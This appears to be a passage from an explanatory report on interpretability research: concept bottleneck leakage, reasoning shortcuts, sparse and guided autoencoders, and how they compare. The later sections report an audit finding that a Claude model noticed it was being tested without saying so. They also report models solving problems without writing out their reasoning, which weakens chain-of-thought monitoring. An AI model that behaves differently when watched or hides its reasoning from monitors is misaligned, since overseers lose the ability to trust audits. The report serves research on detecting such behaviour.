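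Designers can respond by restricting what f can learn from the scores. They can round the scores to yes or no, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, so that 0.9 and 0.8 both become yes. Training f on the true labels also prevents it from learning to exploit small differences in g's scores. In the bird test, this separate training lowered accuracy by about four points. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption and trains a text classifier on the captions, with no access to the pixels.

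Another reply is that some leakage is worth having. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that confining f to the concepts can greatly reduce accuracy in models that have other routes for information. This defence is reasonable if people mainly want correct answers and their list of concepts is incomplete. It is weaker if they want to check the model's reasons, because they cannot read the leaked information. This criticism applies especially to Concept Embedding Models. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that their richer representations tend to increase leakage and may make them less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out this point formally.

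### Right answers from wrong concepts

Many neuro-symbolic models learn their concepts from the final answers and a rule, without concept labels. They can satisfy the rule with concepts whose meanings are other than the intended ones, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The DeepProbLog network that labelled every digit 0 is an early case.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a network that learns to read handwritten digits from two sums: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network could read all four digits correctly, but it could also read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the training data. Only one of them reads all four digits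 correctly.

Two more examples would solve the problem. If two images of a 2 have the label 4, the network must read a 2 as 2, and therefore the 3 as 3. If two images of a 4 have the label 8, it must read a 4 as 4, and therefore the 5 as 5. This works only if the network reads each image separately and in the same way. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested this condition with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. Among DeepProbLog models that got nearly all the sums right, 97% had learned a shortcut without the condition, and none had with it. ELLIS lists Stefano Teso of the University of Trento, a co-author of both papers, as a Member, but its page on him names no research programme.

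More data cannot stop a model from confusing two concepts if the rule treats them alike. Suppose a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that labels pedestrians as red lights will still stop whenever it should, so the mistake can go uncorrected even if the training data include every possible scene. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the model in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to this kind of symmetry in the rules.

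A reasoning shortcut becomes impossible when the rules, the training data and the restrictions on the network together leave only the correct reading. There are several ways to get there:

- **Add a second task.** A sum of 5 allows six ordered pairs of digits, but a sum of 5 and a product of 6 allow only 2 and 3, in either order. In one test by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, DeepProbLog scored 0 out of 100 for its concepts after learning sums alone, 38 after learning products alone, and 99.8 after learning both.
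- **Label the concepts.** Labels for every concept in every possible combination would leave no room for a wrong reading, but they are expensive. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, adding labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61, while its score for the driving decisions fell from 71 to 68.
- **Restrict the network.** Reading each digit separately was enough when the training data included all 100 pairs. It was not enough when they included only 16, chosen so that even digits never appeared with odd ones.

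The 2023 paper found no general method for avoiding reasoning shortcuts, and the 2025 overview still describes avoiding them without much labelling as an open problem. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues add that a model with a reasoning shortcut may be usable if people need only correct answers under familiar conditions. But the shortcut removes a main reason for choosing a neuro-symbolic model, because the model may explain its decision to stop by citing a red light that isn't there.

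### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Labelling 112 properties of birds is a lot of work, and most tasks have no such labels, so many researchers now use a language model instead. In the hate speech recognition system described in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), people choose a list of adjectives and a language model judges how well each one describes a text. Other systems let the language model propose the concepts too. This saves labour, but when the language model judges wrongly, the resulting concept looks as readable as a correct one. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak.

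Other methods find concepts first and look for names afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns concepts at several layers inside a language model, without a list of concepts from people or another model. Learning concepts this way requires no labels, but someone still has to work out what the concepts mean.

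Researchers are also building bottlenecks into language models. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts them into an existing model so that users can adjust concepts while it runs. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should plan a language model's concepts from the start instead of trying to recover them after training. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed list of concepts still often reduces accuracy because it leaves out information the task needs.

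A much longer list of concepts may leave out less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts. Its developers hope to increase that number to millions. Nobody could check that many one by one. A user could still look at the few that contributed most to an output, but would have to trust that their names are accurate.

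## How far the work connects to mechanistic interpretability

Most large language models, unlike Steerling, have no built-in concepts for a user to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal features and computations to find out how it produces its behaviour. AI safety researchers hope this work will expose hidden goals or deception that a model's answers don't reveal. Kersting's group has published at least two papers in this field, and other ELLIS researchers also work in it.

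### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates layer by layer. A single unit of the model, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that may each stand for one thing, such as Korean text. They call a feature monosemantic if it has a single meaning.

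The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It might convert 4,096 activation values into 24,576 possible features, set all but the strongest to zero, and reconstruct the original values from those that remain. Restricting how many features are active encourages them to specialise. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one means, for example by reading the texts that activate it most.

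Researchers can change a feature and see how the model responds. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with a model that answers questions about images. Raising the activation of a "pencil" feature changed the text the model wrote.

A circuit is a group of features that interact to produce a particular behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Features that detect harm interacted with features linked to refusal, which made the model draw less on the part of the question that contained the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal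 feature raised accuracy to 93%.

This kind of test matters because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. Delfosse and colleagues used similar reasoning when they hid the opponent in Pong, although they changed the game rather than the network.

### Current use and limits

In 2026, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude had registered that it was being tested but did not say so. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could look safe in an audit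 and act differently in use.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can be plausible but wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic also still uses sparse autoencoders. It used features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" to examine a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*.

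Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some comparisons with simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025) tested methods on 500 concepts and found that even simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders at steering, or pushing a model's output towards or away from a concept. Single neurons may also be more useful than earlier work suggested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that carefully chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

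Researchers also disagree about what they are looking for. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a feature might count as monosemantic because it reliably detects one concept, because it has a short description, or because it plays one role in the model's computation. A feature can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

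### Building structure in or finding it afterwards

Concept-based and symbolic models pursue the same broad aim of understanding a model's reasons, but they start from the other end.

| | Concept-based and symbolic models | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| When structure enters | Designers choose concepts or a form of rule before training | Researchers look for structure in a finished network |
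| Who names the concepts | Usually people, in advance | People or language models, after finding a feature |
| Evidence that an explanation is faithful | The design forces the answer to pass through readable steps | Changing a feature changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Size of the models | Mostly small networks for one task, with a few recent language models | Often language models with billions of parameters |

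Both kinds of evidence for faithfulness have gaps. Designing a model to compute its answer from a score for "curved beak" doesn't ensure that the score represents only that, as research on leakage shows. An intervention can show that a feature affects the answer, but not that the feature is named correctly or that no other feature matters. In Anthropic's multiple-choice experiment, about nine of the 129 answers were still wrong after the researchers suppressed the refusal feature.

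The difference in naming matters most for safety. An ornithologist can list most of the properties needed to identify a bird, but someone looking for deception may not know what form it will take. A fixed list cannot include a concept that nobody thought of. Features found after training can be unexpected, though they may have no clear name.

### Giving a concept its own feature

Kersting's group combined the two approaches by training a sparse autoencoder to represent some concepts chosen in advance. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) attached an autoencoder to Meta's Llama3-8B, without changing the language model itself, and reserved one feature for a concept with labelled examples, such as toxicity. A decision tree needed up to 98% fewer nodes to recognise a concept from this autoencoder's features than from those of an ordinary one. Turning the toxicity feature down reduced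 the toxicity of the model's text by about 15% on average and by up to 30%.

The group's next paper, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), explains why the group thought labels were necessary. It cites evidence that two sparse autoencoders with the same design and data tend to learn different features, so a researcher who wants to monitor toxicity cannot count on finding a feature for it. The paper covers 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as telephone numbers.

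The autoencoder still learns to rebuild the model's activations, but training adds a penalty for each reserved feature:

penalty = −[y × ln(f) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − f)]

Here y is the label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and f is the feature's value between 0 and 1. For a toxic passage, the penalty is 0.11 if the toxicity feature has a value of 0.9, and 1.61 if it has a value of 0.2. Training therefore pushes the feature towards 1 on toxic passages and towards 0 on others. The remaining features have no labels and can represent anything that helps to rebuild the activations. After training, the reserved feature was the most informative one for its concept in all 26 cases.

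### How well the concepts stay in place

The researchers also wanted to measure whether a concept is concentrated in one feature. Their score is

score = a × (L + G) / 2

where a is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept. L is twice the drop in accuracy after removing that feature. G is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more features. In the ideal case, one feature is always right, the others can only guess (50%), and adding them brings no gain. All three numbers are then 1, and so is the score.

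For user names, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.69 × (0.04 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.26 and the guided one 0.93 × (0.53 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.68. The values of L also show a limit of the method, since removing the best feature lowers accuracy to about 67% in both autoencoders, from 69% in the ordinary one and 93% in the guided one. The guided autoencoder has gained a good detector for user names, but its other features still carry about as much information about them as the ordinary autoencoder's do.

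The improvement also depends on the starting point. The first two columns of scores in the table compare autoencoders that the group trained from scratch on the small labelled datasets. The last two show an existing autoencoder from the research group EleutherAI, trained on 8.5 billion pieces of text, before and after further training with labels.

| Concept | Ordinary, from scratch | Guided, from scratch | EleutherAI's, before | EleutherAI's, after |
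|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Averaged over the datasets, guidance raises the score from 0.27 to 0.52 when training starts from scratch, but adds only 0.07 to 0.09 when applied to EleutherAI's autoencoder. For private information, the further training also made that autoencoder worse at preserving the language model's performance. Its score for this fell from 0.99 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

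Some improvement was to be expected, because the score rewards what the extra penalty trains the autoencoder to do. The size of the improvement also depends on how the score combines L and G. With the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if either number is, the ranking is the same but the ordinary autoencoder looks far worse, averaging 0.03 against 0.38 for the guided one. Later, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposed a score that needs no concept labels and tested it on image models.

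### What the features can control

Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's activations. Härle and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to encourage the concept or subtracting a multiple to suppress it. They measured success by averaging two ratings, one for control of the concept and one for language quality.

On toxicity, the guided autoencoder scored 0.98, against 0.89 for the unsteered model and 0.97 for DiffVec, a simpler method that uses labelled examples to find a steering direction. Its lead over DiffVec was larger for private information (0.53 against 0.42), and the two methods tied when steering toxicity and style together. These results are better for sparse autoencoders than *AxBench* would suggest, but the guided autoencoder has labels that an ordinary one lacks. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse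 "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, a workshop paper, extends SCAR to steer several concepts.

The method works on larger models, but reducing toxicity worsened grammar and spelling by about 1% in Llama3-8B and by 12% in Llama3-70B. Both models date from 2024, so the tests do not show how the method would work on the leading models of 2026.

These experiments are mechanistic interpretability because they examine and change a trained language model's activations. They provide less evidence about hidden goals. Toxic language, Shakespearean style and telephone numbers are all visible in a text, so a developer can collect examples and label them. A hidden goal may leave no visible sign, and labelling it would require knowing what the model was doing internally. A developer could train a model to deceive and label its activations, but a feature learned from those examples might miss another model's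 deception. Härle and colleagues acknowledge more generally that labelled data can be scarce and that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical.

### Company ties and contact with safety laboratories

Both papers are connected to Lab1141, through which TU Darmstadt collaborates with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. One of SCAR's six authors listed Aleph Alpha as an affiliation. On the 2025 paper, three of the seven authors listed Aleph Alpha Research, and another was at Adobe. Kersting, who co-wrote both papers, states on his university page that he is an investor in Aleph Alpha, which could benefit from better ways to control language models. The group has published the code for the 2025 paper, so other researchers can check its results.

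The connection to safety laboratories is clearest in the methods. The 2025 paper builds on sparse autoencoder research from Anthropic and OpenAI, and uses a technique from OpenAI's work that keeps only the strongest features. Its acknowledgements list Aleph Alpha Research as a partner, along with German public funders and research centres, but no AI safety laboratory.

According to ELLIS, OpenAI researchers took part in a workshop that three ELLIS units and the Helmholtz Foundation Model Initiative held in Berlin in March 2025. The workshop was about using large AI models in science, so it is weak evidence of cooperation on safety.

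Neither Tresp nor Frasconi is an author of the two Darmstadt papers. ELLIS's annual report lists a 2025 paper by Frasconi on tuning learning algorithms and one by Steffen Staab on answering complex queries. The list covers only papers that researchers at ELLIS sites in different countries wrote together, so it is a poor guide to whether Frasconi and Staab also study the internals of language models.

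### Interpretability elsewhere in ELLIS

Other parts of ELLIS are more explicitly interested in interpretability or the risks of AI. The Human-centric Machine Learning programme lists interpretability among its aims. According to ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS HCML Workshop 2023* (2023), the programme held a workshop in November 2023 that set aside time to brainstorm about regulation and the "existential risks" of AI. The source puts "existential risks" in quotation marks, which may indicate some distance from the term.

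That workshop included both approaches to interpretability. Krishna Gummadi spoke about estimating the knowledge hidden in language models, while Plamen Angelov and Dmitry Kangin presented neural networks that are interpretable by design. ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS / ELIAS HCML Workshop 2024* (2024) lists the same item on existential risks in the agenda for June 2024. The meeting took place in Helsinki the day before the Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning workshop at the same conference. The discussion item shows that the programme considered catastrophic risk relevant, but it is far from a research project on the subject.

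Language researchers in ELLIS study the mechanisms of trained networks more directly. Yonatan Belinkov of the Haifa unit wrote a 2025 paper with Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle on whether language models use separate mechanisms for the rules of language and for using it. A model's answers alone cannot settle this question. In another paper on ELLIS's list, Przemyslaw Biecek of the Warsaw unit and Wojciech Samek of the Berlin unit call for serious work on the verification, explanation and control of AI systems.

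### Which approach gives better assurance

The best argument for interpretability by design is that it can show that a model does not do something. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's model uses an applicant's postcode to decide on loans. If the model consists of twenty rules, the regulator can read them all and confirm that none uses the postcode. If the model is a large neural network, the regulator might search its features and find none for postcodes, but the information could be spread over many features, or a different autoencoder might have found a postcode feature. Only a complete account of the network would settle the question, and the leading laboratories have turned to more limited aims.

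This advantage is greatest when the inputs already have clear meanings, as they do in a loan application. It is weaker when leakage or reasoning shortcuts can distort the concepts, or when there are too many rules to read, as with AnyBURL.

The reason to study trained networks is that people already use them. A readable loan model doesn't reveal whether Claude or GPT-6 is hiding something, and a developer is unlikely to replace either with a less capable model just because the replacement's concepts have names. Users also can't always rely on a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As this continues, inspecting activations may become the only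 way to notice some kinds of misbehaviour.

The argument for a readable model is stronger when a decision depends on a few well-understood inputs, especially if the model is about as accurate as a neural network. Developers of general-purpose language models currently have little choice but to study the trained network, even though finding no sign of deception does not rule it out. Guided autoencoders help when developers already know which concept they want to monitor and have reliable examples of it.
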